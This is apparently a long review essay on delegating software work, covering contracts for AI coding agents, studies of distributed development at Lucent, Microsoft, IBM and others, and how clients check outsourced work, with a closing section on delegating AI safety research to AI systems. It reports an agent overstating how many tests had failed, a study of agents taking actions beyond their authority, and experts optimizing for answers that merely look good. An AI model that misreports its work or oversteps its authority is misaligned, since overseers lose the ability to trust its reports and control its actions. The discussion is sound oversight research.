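Gholinejad has built a tool for this way of working but reports no measurements of its effect. In the current version, an agent does the review against the records, so somebody still has to trust an agent. The records can also have gaps. The developers of the shop's old payments code had no reason to write down the assumption that later led to the double charge. But the engineer could write "no order is ever charged twice" without reading any of the 30,000 lines, and if she thought to do so, a checker would have something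 definite to test.

### A contract for the agent

Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested whether agents do better when given a more formal order. Schmalbach designed the experiment in advance, and one of Anthropic's Claude models then built the test program, ran the agents, did the statistics and drafted the paper. The agents and the reviewers of the work were also Claude models.

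The agents did ten small jobs, such as fixing a faulty date filter, on a program of about 600 lines. Some received an ordinary request, like one from a colleague. Others received a delegation contract, which set out the goal, the files they could change, the tests they should run and the evidence they had to return. A few also had to fill in a detailed report form.

All 64 runs passed hidden tests, with or without a contract, and no agent changed a file it shouldn't have. But the contracts did change what the agents reported. The share of agents that mentioned the known limitations of their work rose from zero to 80%, and the average score for the quality of the evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 on a five-point scale. The contracts increased token use by 13% and running time by 38%. The weaker of the two models benefited more because the stronger one already wrote better reports.

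Every run succeeded, so the experiment can't show whether the extra evidence would help a reviewer catch bad work. Reviewers accepted nearly everything in both groups. The reports also more than doubled in length, and a long, orderly report might make a faulty change look sound. One agent without a contract fixed its bug correctly but reported that four tests had been failing when only two had, and one of the three reviewers missed the mistake.

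No agent overstepped its authority, so the experiment also couldn't test the contracts' limits on authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some wrote rules in advance, others approved each action as it came up, and a third group had an AI model review the actions. The advance rules blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than either alternative. But approval wasn't a strong safeguard, because a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

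## Communication between sites, and its effect on delay and defects

A specification never settles everything, so developers answer many questions by talking to one another as they work. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) cites a company whose developers averaged 75 minutes a day of unplanned conversation. It also cites research that found engineers with offices 30 metres apart talked almost as rarely as those many miles apart.

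Most of the evidence on what happens when developers lose these conversations comes from distributed development within one company, not from outsourcing.

### Delays at Lucent

Herbsleb and Mockus studied two departments at Lucent, the telecommunications company. The first had about 145 people in Britain, Germany and India, and the second about 90 in the American Midwest and Ireland. One of the Indian sites belonged to an outside contractor, but it took part in projects much as Lucent's own sites did.

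Both departments organised their work as modification requests, each for a new function or a repair. Their change-tracking system recorded who opened each request, who changed the code and when. Herbsleb and Mockus measured how long each of the 7,201 requests from a two-year period took, from the first code change to the last.

In the first department, a request took an average of 5 days when everyone involved worked at one site and 12.7 days when they worked at two or more. In the second, the averages were 7 and 18 days. In both departments, a request split between sites took about two and a half times as long. Herbsleb and Mockus had finished analysing the first department before they looked at the second, so they couldn't have adjusted their method to get matching results.

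They also surveyed the first department, and 92 people estimated how often in the past month they had waited for information, a discussion or a decision. Delays were about as frequent across sites (1.9 a month) as within a site (2.1), but those across sites lasted 2.4 days on average, compared with 0.9 within a site. These averages apparently count people who reported no delays as zero. Without them, the averages would be about 4.6 days across sites and 2.1 within one.

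Developers had equal numbers of delays within and across sites, but in a typical week they dealt with 16 people at their own site and only about five elsewhere. Delays per person they dealt with were therefore roughly three times as common across sites.

Lucent's customers would have seen a smaller relative difference. Herbsleb, Mockus and colleagues (2001), in *An Empirical Study of Global Software Development*, counted the first department's time from the day of the request. By that measure, requests took 20.5 days at one site and 27.1 days across sites, a third longer. Both kinds of request spent about two weeks waiting for approval and for somebody to start. Splitting the work added about a week whether or not that wait is counted.

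### More people on each change

A request split between sites might take longer because big changes are slow anyway and are more likely to involve several sites. The same could be true of changes that touch many modules. Or splitting the work might bring in more people, who then slow it down.

To choose between these explanations, Herbsleb and Mockus first used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others equal. They included the number of people, the amount and spread of the changes, the date, the urgency and whether the request was a repair. With these held equal, splitting a request between sites made no significant difference to how long it took. By this estimate, four people in two countries would take about as long as four people in one building to make a similar change.

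They then drew a diagram in which a line joined two factors only if they were still correlated after accounting for the others. Lines joined "several sites" to the number of people, and the number of people to the time taken. No line joined "several sites" to the time taken, the size of the change or the number of modules. This was true in both departments and counts against the first two explanations. Distance seems to have slowed the work mainly by bringing in more people.

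More people means many more possible conversations. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, cite Fred Brooks's count of the pairs who might need to talk. Among n people, there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Each person can pair up with n − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice. Two people make one pair, four make six and eight make 28. Not every pair has to talk, which is why Cataldo and Herbsleb's coordination measure considers which files each person works on. But each new person is somebody else who may need an explanation or have to agree to a change.

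Herbsleb and Mockus suggest several explanations, which they call speculative, for why a request split between sites needs more people. Suppose a programmer in Germany has to change code that a colleague in Britain knows well. If they worked on the same corridor, ten minutes of advice might be enough. At a distance, the programmer may not know whom to ask, and may recruit two people who each know half the answer. Or the programmer may find the right expert but not understand the e-mailed explanation, so the expert has to make the change.

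The Lucent records included only people who opened a request or changed the code, so they left out experts who only gave informal advice. Delay could also be the reason more people were involved, rather than the result, since a request that has dragged on for a week may attract extra helpers.

The survey supports the idea that developers knew too little about their distant colleagues. They communicated with most of their local contacts at least once a day and with most of their distant ones less than once a week. They found people at other sites harder to identify and reach, and heard about changes in plans later. But they reported no more disagreement about priorities across sites than within them.

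Respondents also said that they helped overloaded colleagues at other sites as readily as local ones, but that distant colleagues were less helpful in return. The respondents were largely one another's distant colleagues, so some of them were misjudging how much help they gave or received.

The sites didn't become more independent over time. In the first department, the share of split requests rose from about 12% to 23% over two and a half years. In the second, it varied between 24% and 45% over three and a half years, with no clear trend.

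### Failures in Windows Vista

Late software isn't necessarily faulty, because a team may use the extra days to sort out its misunderstandings. Bird and colleagues studied faults rather than delays, comparing failures after release across more than 3,000 components of Windows Vista, each a single program or library file.

They classed a component as distributed if at least 25% of the changes to it came from outside its owner's location. A location could be a building, a campus or a continent, so they repeated the analysis with different boundaries. In their main comparison, distributed components had 9.2% more failures. After they accounted for the number of developers, the difference fell to 4.6%, small enough to be due to chance.

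The table breaks this down by distance. Each component belongs to the smallest area that accounts for at least 75% of its changes. The last two columns compare its failures with those of components built in one building.

| Smallest area | Share of components | Difference in failures | Difference after accounting for number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building | 68% | – | – |
| Buildings sharing a cafeteria | 2.3% | +15.1% | +2.6% |
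| One campus | 17% | +16.3% | +3.9% |
| Neighbouring campuses | 5.6% | +12.6% | +6.3% |
| One continent | 0.2% | +2.6% | +8.3% |
| Several continents | 5.9% | −5.1% | −3.9% |

In the last column, only the rows for one campus and neighbouring campuses are statistically significant. Before that adjustment, components built across a single campus did worse than those built across continents. This fits the research on offices 30 metres apart, since a walk across campus may be enough to end casual conversation. Microsoft may also have prepared more carefully for work with India than for work between buildings on the same campus.

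Adjusting for the number of developers is right if distributed components had more of them only because large components tend to involve more developers and more sites. But if distance itself brings in more people, as it seems to have done at Lucent, the adjustment leaves out part of the harm distance does. The full effect would then be closer to 9.2%, which is still small.

Bird and colleagues checked whether managers had kept the difficult components at one site, which would make distributed work look safer than it is. They compared the size, complexity, dependencies, test coverage and change history of distributed and single-site components. They found hardly any difference apart from the number of people involved, so this kind of selection probably doesn't explain the result.

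Microsoft's way of working is a more likely explanation. The company built Vista in-house with shared tools and processes, and early in the project it sent experienced engineers from its headquarters to Hyderabad. Most of them were originally from India, and they put people at the two sites in touch. Staff took turns working odd hours to join calls with other time zones. On average, one engineer made 49% of the changes to a component, so it was usually clear whom to ask.

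Bird and colleagues couldn't tell how much each practice helped. They also saw no reason to expect the same result from an outsourced project.

### Reporting lines

Nagappan and colleagues looked at Vista's organisation chart rather than at where its engineers worked, because engineers in different countries can have the same manager, as some did at Microsoft, and engineers in the same corridor may belong to departments whose staff rarely speak to each other. For each of 3,404 components, they calculated eight measures, including how many engineers had worked on it, how many of them had since left and how many departments had made a substantial share of the changes. They used these measures to predict which components would be prone to failure after release.

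The table compares the result with predictions from more traditional measures.

| Basis of the prediction | Flagged components that were failure-prone | Failure-prone components that were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
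| Faults found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Good predictors aren't necessarily causes. For example, many departments may work on a component because it was already troublesome. One of the eight measures is also just the number of edits, which has little to do with how a company is organised.

Still, in both the Vista and Lucent studies, the number of people involved mattered more than their location. Using distance alone, Bird and colleagues could explain only 2% of the variation in failures between components. Adding the number of developers raised this to 33%.

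### IBM's Jazz and Motorola's phone system

In *Communication in Software Engineering Teams*, Nguyen (2009) checked whether newer tools and methods had reduced the delays found at Lucent. Nguyen studied IBM's Jazz project, whose 151 members worked at 16 sites in North America and Europe. They discussed each job in written comments attached to it, and Nguyen measured the average time between comments.

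| Sites taking part in the discussion | Jobs | Mean response time (days) | Median response time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,543 | 18.9 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2,448 | 16.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 406 | 13.2 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 66 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

The mean falls with more sites because some one-site jobs went months without a comment. The median better represents an ordinary job, and it was about 25% higher with two sites than with one. Across all the jobs, the number of sites was barely correlated with response time (0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1) or completion time (0.11).

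Extra people don't seem to have slowed Jazz much either. The correlation between the number of people commenting and the time taken to finish was only 0.14.

Different measures probably explain part of the disagreement with the Lucent results. Colleagues in the same office can discuss a job in person and write nothing down, which makes their recorded response times look slow. The Lucent figures came from changes to code, which developers had to record wherever they worked.

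Jazz was also an unusually favourable case for distributed work. Its members had long experience of it, and they used the product they were building, a programming tool designed for teams at several sites. They held their discussions in writing, where the rest of the project could find them. Nguyen thinks these tools and methods explain why distance had little effect, but had no similar team without them to compare with Jazz.

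Motorola's figures are harder to interpret. Bird and colleagues reproduce defect densities from a project in which seven groups at six locations built a trial version of a third-generation mobile phone system. The densities ranged from 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code in Singapore to 1.3 for one of the two American groups. The American groups together had about 1.1 defects per thousand lines, and the five Asian and Australian groups together had about 0.4. The project as a whole had a lower defect density than the industry average.

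So distance didn't ruin the product, but the figures don't show that it was harmless, because no version was built at a single site for comparison. The differences could also come from the groups' skills or from what each had to build. Motorola also sent liaisons between sites and made each site responsible for whole parts of the system from start to finish.

A low defect density may mean only that little effort went into finding defects. *Defect Detection Effectiveness and Product Quality in Global Software Development* compares 216 software units that nine organisations built for one Ericsson project. In that project, defect density was a better guide to how well an organisation found defects than to how good its software was. Singapore's defect density of 0.1 could therefore mean excellent code or weak testing.

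*Improving Validation Activities in a Global Software Development* (Ebert, Hernandez Parro et al., 2001) examined 87 code inspections at the telecommunications company Alcatel, in which several people read through new code looking for defects. Teams that worked and inspected code in one place found 25 defects per thousand statements, while scattered teams that inspected it remotely found 13. Alcatel's managers considered a high count a good sign. The engineers had similar experience with the software, so Ebert and colleagues concluded that the remote inspections were missing defects. If so, distance may make software look better before release by making its defects harder to find.

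### Projects done for clients

Ramasubbu and Balan (2007), in *Globally Distributed Software Development Project Performance*, studied work that clients had bought from a vendor. They had records of 42 projects at one large software company, each divided between a centre in India and one in the United States. If the two centres did a% and b% of the work, the project's dispersion was

100² − a² − b².

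A project done entirely at one centre would score 0. A 90/10 split scores 1,800, an 80/20 split 3,200 and an even split 5,000.

More evenly divided projects produced less per hour of work. In the researchers' model, a 1% rise in dispersion was associated with a fall of about 1% in productivity. Going from a 70/30 split, which is close to the average, to a 50/50 split would therefore reduce productivity by about 16%. Dispersion had no significant direct effect on the number of defects that clients found before signing off the project.

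One of the researchers, who had watched the teams at work, noticed that news of a client's change or a new schedule often reached only one of the two centres. Planners also lacked full control over both centres. Cultural differences probably mattered little, because nearly all the staff at both centres came from India.

The vendor's strict procedures may have prevented some defects. Projects that put more effort into reviews and tests were more productive, and Ramasubbu and Balan conclude that such work can offset most of the loss from dispersion. But their model doesn't show whether reviews help dispersed projects more than others or help every project equally.

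A larger study seems to contradict this one. In *Configuring global software teams*, Ramasubbu, Cataldo and colleagues (2011) analysed 362 projects at four companies, with two to six sites each. Each additional site was associated with about 1.55 times as much code per person-hour and about 2.3 times as many defects per thousand lines. Greater distance was also associated with higher productivity and more defects. The earlier study found that dispersion reduced productivity and had no clear effect on defects.

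The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. The 2007 dispersion score is highest when two centres share the work equally, whereas the 2011 study counted sites and measured uneven staffing separately. In the 2011 study, unevenly staffed projects were more productive, which agrees with the 2007 result. But the agreement is uncertain, because when the researchers sorted 294 of the projects into broad types, those with balanced teams were the most productive.

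Ramasubbu and colleagues suggest that each task may take longer across sites while the project gains from doing more tasks at once. That could shorten the schedule, but it doesn't explain why people would write more code per hour. Selection might explain it, because a manager can split a project across six sites if it divides easily, but would hesitate if its parts depend heavily on one another. Measuring output in lines of code may also overstate the productivity of projects with many sites, because when two sites unknowingly write the same function, both copies count.

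The rise in defects is more worrying for a client. It also differs sharply from the small effect in Vista, but everyone at Microsoft used the same tools and worked to the same release date. The 362 projects varied in their methods, contracts and types of software, and statistical controls can only partly correct for these differences.

### Measured rework

Few of these studies measured rework. Ramasubbu and Balan recorded the hours each project spent implementing design changes. These averaged 0.44% of all hours, and no project exceeded 4.4%.

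This is only part of the rework. Testing and correcting errors took another 20% of the hours, and the published data don't separate the two. All 42 projects were spread across sites, so they don't show whether working at one site would have reduced either figure.

Alcatel used a wider measure in its own distributed projects: the total cost of finding and correcting every defect, adjusted for the size of the software. This cost fell to 77% of its 1997 level in 1998 and to 45% of that level in 1999.

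Over those years, Alcatel brought more of its teams and inspections together in one place. It also had experienced engineers coach beginners on the job, gave each team responsibility for a complete set of features, and began combining everyone's code continuously instead of late in the project. Ebert and colleagues found lower costs with each change, but the changes overlapped and weren't randomly assigned, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in costs each one caused.

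Some of the saving came from finding defects sooner. The share of defects that Alcatel found during design rose from 15% in 1995 to 51% in 1999. If two sites disagree about what a message between their modules means, fixing the problem during design may take an hour, but fixing it after both have written and tested their code could take a week.

Alcatel's figures understate the cost of rework because the company priced defects that customers found as if its own testers had found them, which left out penalties and repairs at customers' premises. The only comparison is with Alcatel's own past, so the figures show that a distributed company can greatly reduce rework, but not how much of that rework was due to distance.

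### Faster answers and unasked questions

AI agents could remove most of the waiting. An agent can reply in seconds at any hour, and it doesn't put aside questions because they come from another country. If the German programmer had asked an agent that knew the British code, the answer might have come in less than a minute instead of several days. The programmer might also have needed help from fewer people.

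But fast answers only help if someone asks the question. Herbsleb and Mockus cite an earlier study by Herbsleb and Grinter in which different sites made conflicting assumptions without realising it. Khatua and colleagues found similar trouble in pairs of AI agents, even though the agents could message each other.

Informal talk can expose such conflicts because people mention things without knowing that they matter. Suppose two developers are writing the online shop's new payments code in the same room. One complains that the bank is often slow to reply and says she will have the program resend the request. The other, who is writing the code that records payments, asks what happens if the first request went through. She had no reason to send him a formal question, because resending seemed to affect only her own code.

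Workers in factored cognition can't have this conversation, because none of them knows what the others are doing. The worker on the resending code can complete the subtask exactly as specified and never learn that the recording code was written to receive only one request per order. A developer at Lucent who dealt with five distant colleagues a week had a better chance of discovering such a conflict.

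Copies of one AI model may make conflicting assumptions less often than strangers would, because they have the same training. But they can also make the same mistake. If every copy wrongly assumes that the bank ignores duplicate requests, comparing their work won't reveal it.

Letting all the workers talk to one another would defeat much of the purpose of dividing the work. Assigning one worker to each file in the payments code would create almost 80,000 pairs of workers. AI agents might handle that many conversations, but the engineer who has to approve the release could read only a tiny fraction of them.

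She could instead have each worker list what it assumed about the rest of the program, and have another AI system look for contradictions. Five assumptions per file would make 2,000 short statements, few enough for her to check a sample herself. If one worker wrote "each order produces one payment request" and another wrote "a request may go out twice", the double charge would be easy to spot. The lists would still leave out any assumptions the workers didn't realise they were making.

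Microsoft and Motorola dealt with such gaps partly by moving people between sites. The closest equivalent would be an agent that works on the resending code and then reviews the recording code with its earlier work still in memory. The agent could notice a conflict that neither worker had thought to write down. But its review would no longer be a self-contained subtask, so the engineer would need to understand both pieces of code to judge the review.

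## How clients check deliveries and choose vendors

Even when the two sides communicate well, the client has to decide whether to pay for the program it receives. It can test the program on delivery, check the work in stages, or try to hire a vendor whose work needs less checking. The evidence on how well these methods work comes from freelance marketplaces and outsourcing between firms.

### Acceptance tests

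*Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing* describes how Jørgensen, acting as an ordinary client on the marketplace vWorker in 2012, paid six vendors to build the same small database system from the same 11-page specification. The request had drawn 16 proposals, priced from $99 to $15,660. The six chosen vendors all had average ratings of at least 9.5 out of 10 from earlier clients, and their CVs and proposals looked about equally good.

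| Vendor | Price | Hours worked | Errors in acceptance test (major ones) | Vendor's estimate for a later extension | Readability of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $412 | 29 | 20 (4) | 2 hours | Good |
| B | $799 | 84 | 36 (13) | 12 hours | Medium |
| C | $1,250 | 187 | 25 (7) | 22 hours | Medium |
| D | $2,177 | 242 | 30 (7) | 17 hours | Medium |
| E | $5,177 | 527 | 40 (16) | 54 hours | Very poor |
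| F | $5,684 | 474 | 27 (5) | 40 hours | Poor |

Jørgensen ran the same prepared test cases on every delivery and accepted a system only once it passed them all. All six vendors' systems had at least four major errors, which would have prevented release or left the system far from what the specification required. Even a client that chose the best vendor would have bought a faulty system if it had paid without testing.

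To write such a test, a client has to know what the program should do in each case, but doesn't have to know how to program. A bookkeeper could test an invoicing program with last month's invoices, whose totals are already known. But if none of those invoices included a refund, the test wouldn't show whether the program handles refunds correctly.

An acceptance test also shows little about how much work the software will take to change later. Jørgensen held all six vendors to the same tests, but their estimates for adding the same extension afterwards ranged from 2 to 54 hours.

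### Code review

A reader of the code can look for reasons later changes might be expensive. Jørgensen had an outside programmer rate how readable each vendor's code was. The ratings are one person's judgement, and the extension estimates don't clearly support them. Vendor F's code got a poor rating, but F expected the extension to take only 8% as long as the original system. B and C, with medium ratings, expected 14% and 12%. The slow vendors seem to have given high estimates mainly because they were slow at everything. Having one new programmer extend all six systems would have been a better test.

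Looking at the code revealed a maintenance problem with Vendor E's system that the acceptance test could not. E delivered 19,000 lines for maintainers to deal with, while none of the other vendors delivered more than 5,800. It had apparently adapted an old program, which came with functions nobody had ordered, and then written more code to get around the old program's problems.

A client needs a programmer to do this kind of review. If it has none, it has to hire one and then judge whether the reviewer is any good. Even skilled reviewers miss a lot at a distance, as Alcatel's scattered inspection teams did, and a client's reviewer rarely sits with the vendor's programmers.

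### Milestones and closer supervision

A client who tests the software only at the end won't find a misunderstanding until the vendor has built the whole system around it. To catch problems sooner, clients can set milestones, dates by which the vendor must show a particular part working. A missed milestone or a disappointing demonstration is an early sign that the vendor is late or has misread the specification. But a vendor can meet a milestone by showing screens with little working code behind them, so the client has to know enough to ask for something harder to fake, such as an order that passes through the whole program and ends up on an invoice.

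*Portfolios of Control in Outsourced Software Development Projects* (Choudhury and Sabherwal, 2003) examined how clients changed their controls during five outsourced projects. The clients relied mostly on outcome controls, which judge what the vendor delivers, especially at the start. Later they often added behaviour controls, which govern how the vendor works, for instance by requiring it to follow a certain testing procedure. They also tried to get vendors to supervise themselves better. They relied on goals or values shared with the vendor in only two of the projects.

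The projects generally began with fairly simple controls, and clients often had to add many more after performance problems appeared. This makes it hard to measure whether controls work, because the most heavily controlled projects will include many that already had problems, even if every control helps.

*Control in Internal and Outsourced Software Projects* (Tiwana and Keil, 2009) compared 57 outsourced projects with 79 internal ones. Firms tried to exert more control over the outsourced projects, but control improved performance only in the internal ones. This could be partly because troubled projects attract more control. Another possible reason is that a manager can see whether employees follow a procedure, while a client may have only the vendor's word that it did.

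The kind of involvement matters too. *Agile Software Development Practices and Success in Outsourced Projects* draws on a survey of sponsors and developers in 60 projects. Projects did better when both sides made decisions together and when developers combined their code continuously. They did worse when analysis continued throughout the project. Perhaps joint decisions give the vendor a firm basis for its work, while continuous analysis reopens questions that both sides had settled. It's also possible that projects already in trouble need more analysis.

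### Trial jobs

A client can also test vendors before committing to one. Jørgensen describes a telecommunications company that had two similar projects to outsource and much more work to follow. It received four bids and chose the best two, which it considered about equal in price, competence and references. Each vendor got one project and put about 20 people on it.

One vendor's first delivery was complete, on time and in good condition. The other vendor had trouble understanding what to build and delivered only about 70% of the functions by the deadline. The company estimated that this 70%, including the extra supervision, cost about one and a half times as much as the better vendor's complete project, which is more than twice as much per function delivered.

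A trial of this kind is easier for the client than judging a single delivery. The telecommunications company could compare the two vendors' work without knowing how good software of this type can be. If both had been mediocre, though, the company could not have learned that from the comparison.

vWorker had recently introduced trials in which several vendors did the same paid first piece of a job and the client chose one to finish it. Of the first 176 projects run this way, none failed, compared with 14% of other projects. If trials made no difference, 176 successes in a row would be almost impossible by chance. But clients who paid for trials may have been more careful in other ways, and vendors who agreed to them may have been more confident of their work. Trial projects attracted only about two bids each, compared with ten for ordinary fixed-price projects.

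A later experiment was less encouraging. Jørgensen and Grov (2021) invited 57 experienced, well-rated freelancers to do a two-hour trial task. Thirty-six did it acceptably, and 16 of them later completed projects. Among these 16, trial performance largely did not predict project performance. The trial may have kept out some people who lacked the skills, but it wasn't much use for ranking the rest.

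Sixteen projects is a small sample, and all 16 freelancers had already passed the trial, so the differences between them were smaller and harder to detect. Two hours may also be too short. In the earlier article, Jørgensen recommended at least one to two weeks of work covering every stage of development, with a specification that forces vendors to ask questions. A longer trial costs more, and it doesn't stop a vendor from putting its best developers on the trial and average ones on the rest of the project.

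### Process certification

Clients without the time or knowledge for any of this can look for a certificate. An ISO quality certificate means an outside auditor has found that the vendor follows documented procedures. The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) rates a software firm's procedures from level 1 to 5. Clients can use either without understanding software. But both describe how the vendor works in general, and a firm with good procedures can still deliver a bad program.

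Arora and Asundi (1999), in *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development*, studied ISO certification among Indian software firms. Certified firms grew faster, and there was some evidence that they earned more for their size, which would fit with clients paying more for better work. In interviews and visits, however, most firms regarded certification as a marketing ploy. Some firms adopted more systematic methods as a result of certification, but a client can't tell from the certificate which firms did.

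Marketplace skill tests have a similar weakness. On vWorker, low-scoring vendors had only slightly more failures than high-scoring ones, other things being equal. Vendors who had never taken a test did considerably worse. Jørgensen suspects that less skilled vendors avoided the tests. If so, clients learn more from a vendor's willingness to be tested than from the score.

### How much the client needs to know about software

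Clients usually outsource software through a black-box approach, in which they hand over formal requirements and neither side learns much about the other's field. In *Beyond the black box*, Tiwana (2004) concluded from 209 custom software projects that each side's knowledge has to fit the kind of project. *Knowledge Partitioning in Outsourced Software Development* (Tiwana, 2003) gives the measurements behind this idea. Vendors in Russia, Ireland and India did the projects for American clients. The average project took a team of 16 people about 11 months.

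Tiwana asked client and vendor managers how much the client knew about the technical side of the project and how much the vendor knew about the client's business. The study's outcome measure was how well the design combined the two kinds of knowledge. Projects that scored higher on it also went less over budget and got better ratings from clients.

Neither the client's technical knowledge nor the vendor's business knowledge made a clear difference on its own. Together with two measures of how new the project was, they explained only 2.4% of the variation in the outcome. When Tiwana allowed the effect of knowledge to depend on what was new about a project, the share explained rose to 21.5%.

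The vendor's knowledge of the client's business helped when the idea behind the software was new to the vendor. A vendor that has built ten payroll systems can fill many gaps in the requirements for an eleventh, but it can't do that for a kind of product it has never seen. The client's technical knowledge helped when the methods or tools were new to the vendor. According to Tiwana, a client with that knowledge can tell whether the new methods are working and can check half-finished work.

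In routine projects, the client's technical knowledge brought no clear benefit. It seemed to do harm, and Tiwana suggests that knowledgeable clients interfere and ask for extra features. But the harm was no longer statistically significant after Tiwana accounted for other factors, such as how closely the two sides worked together. Of these factors, only close contact had a clear effect. The lack of a clear effect from the vendor's CMM level is another reason not to rely heavily on certificates.

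The sample probably leaves out most projects that failed badly, because Tiwana asked the head of each vendor to name a major project it had recently completed, and few would choose one that ended in court. Technical knowledge might matter most in those projects, where a client has to recognise that a confident vendor is failing.

### What predicted failure on a marketplace

The largest body of evidence is vWorker's records. Jørgensen analysed 785,325 projects from 2001 to 2012, most of them very small, and looked for warning signs a client could have seen before work began. Fourteen per cent of the projects failed, and about four-fifths of these failures were cancellations.

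The table shows how each feature relates to the odds of failure, with the other features held constant. A figure below 1 means lower odds of failure.

| Feature of the project | Odds of failure multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Client had hired this vendor before | 0.17 |
| Vendor had a low failure rate on earlier projects | 0.51 |
| Client had a low failure rate on earlier projects | 0.51 |
| Client chose a bid at or above the average, not one at least 20% below it | 0.85 |
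| Vendor was in a distant region | 0.99 (no clear effect) |
| Vendor had never taken a skill test | 1.67 |
| Price was ten times as high | 1.91 |

The odds of failure are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. If a project with a new vendor has a 20% chance of failing, its odds of failure are 0.25. Multiplying by 0.17 gives about 0.04, so a similar project with a vendor the client has used before has about a 4% chance of failing.

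Part of this effect must come from selection, because clients rarely rehire a vendor that let them down. It is still just as useful to a client, since an earlier job tests the vendor on real work. But the overall failure rate of 14% shouldn't reassure a new client. Jørgensen's *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers* reports a failure rate of 7% when only one vendor bid and 28% when several did. Most of the single bidders had worked for the client before, while only 11% of the vendors chosen from several bidders had.

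Even with all these signs, a client can't predict failure very precisely. Jørgensen fitted the model to projects up to 2008 and tested it on later ones. The model flagged 75% of the projects that went on to fail, but only about a quarter of the flagged projects failed. A client that refused every flagged project would have given up almost three successes for each failure it avoided.

Clients who stressed low price had more failures. For vendors of equal skill, choosing a bid 25% below the average was associated with 9% more failures, so a 20% risk would become about 22%. Clients looking for low prices also tended to choose less skilled vendors, which raised the risk further. The effect of price was stronger for larger jobs and barely visible for those under $100.

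One reason is the winner's curse. Suppose ten vendors estimate the same job and are right on average, but some guess too high and others too low. A client that takes the lowest bid has probably chosen a vendor that guessed too low. Jørgensen's formula for the expected shortfall, here as a share of the average estimate, is

(1 − r × A/E) × (1 − w),

where r is the correlation between estimated and actual hours, A and E are the standard deviations of actual and estimated hours (a measure of how widely they vary), and w is the chosen estimate divided by the average one. Say that r is 0.6, estimates vary twice as widely as actual hours, and the client chooses an estimate half as high as the average. The shortfall is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the average estimate is 100 hours and the chosen vendor's is 50, the job will probably take about 85.

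With a fixed price, the vendor should bear the cost of those 35 hours. But it can often make up some of that time by neglecting whatever the specification didn't cover, such as ease of use. A low bid can also come from a very good programmer, as it did with Vendor A, the cheapest of the six vendors that built the database system. Jørgensen admits that a cautious client would probably have rejected Vendor A.

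### What a satisfied client may have missed

Clients judged success in these records, so faults they never found aren't counted. If one in ten of the apparent successes had a serious hidden fault, the true failure rate would be nearly 23%, not 14%.

The ratings are also less informative than they look. In the records used for the price study, 72% of projects got the top score of 10, and clients' written comments show that some who gave an 8 or 9 were quite dissatisfied. Others apparently gave no score to avoid giving a bad one. Vendors with earlier projects but no ratings failed 27% of the time.

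Hidden faults also make the client's own record harder to interpret, though it was almost as informative as the vendor's. Jørgensen cautiously suggests that the client's skill may matter almost as much as the vendor's. Skilled clients probably write better specifications and choose better vendors. But a client that never looks closely at its purchases will also have a long list of successes, because it misses their faults. Rehiring is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a client that missed a vendor's faults the first time may well miss them again. Lax checking is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because most of the recorded failures were cancellations rather than bad ratings.

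### Reputation and the cost of overruns

When a job takes longer than planned, the contract doesn't always settle who pays for the extra work. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 customised software projects by 125 Indian firms. They found that a vendor's likely reputation was related both to its initial contract and to what the two sides agreed after renegotiating, even after accounting for differences between the projects, the clients and the firms.

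Reputation can affect who pays for an overrun, because the client often can't tell what caused it. If a vendor needs 100 extra hours, its programmers may have been slow, or the client may have described the work badly. A vendor with many satisfied clients has a lot to lose by cheating, so the client has some reason to believe its explanation and pay. An unknown vendor may have to cover the cost of the extra hours itself to keep the client. Olken's *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1* draws a similar implication from reputation theory, that sellers may have to take a loss at first to establish a relationship and that contracts will change as it develops.

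Banerjee and Duflo could not observe reputation directly, so they inferred it from firms' characteristics. Rathinam (2004), in *Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations*, likewise used a firm's age, repeat contracts and quality certificates as signs of reputation in India's IT industry. But older firms may also be better at estimating or negotiating.

A vendor's reputation depends on clients noticing bad work and telling others. Olken notes that commercial networks may form where this information is easier to observe, and that they can increase the penalty for breaking a deal. vWorker's published ratings did something similar for strangers, but faults that no client notices don't damage a vendor's reputation.

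### Can people buy work they could not do themselves?

Some people hope to hand over much of AI safety research to AI systems. They would then be relying on work that they might not be able to do themselves. People disagree about whether the long history of hiring human experts is a reason for optimism.

The optimistic argument is that checking work is usually easier than doing it. For example, a bookkeeper can test an invoicing program without being able to write one. Recursive reward modelling relies on much the same assumption.

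Sceptics reply that most buyers who succeeded aren't evidence for this argument. Some could have done the work themselves and hired someone to save time. Others bought a standard product, whose worst faults earlier customers had already found. The rest didn't need the work to be right.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the problem of delegating open-ended work to "experts who are only trying to optimize clear feedback signals". If a client pays for the answer that looks best, such an expert will produce one that looks good, whether or not it is. The client therefore has to make sure that only good answers look good to someone who knows less than the expert. In a talk that year, Ought presented step-by-step judging, which it tried on film reviews with modest results, as a way to approach this problem.

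Many of the clients in the best-documented cases fit the sceptics' description. Simula's software engineering department could surely have built its own web system, and the German bank's programmers had written the programs it wanted to replace. Jørgensen, who tested the six database systems thoroughly, is a software researcher. Half of vWorker's fixed-price jobs cost no more than $50, and a rough result was probably good enough for many of them.

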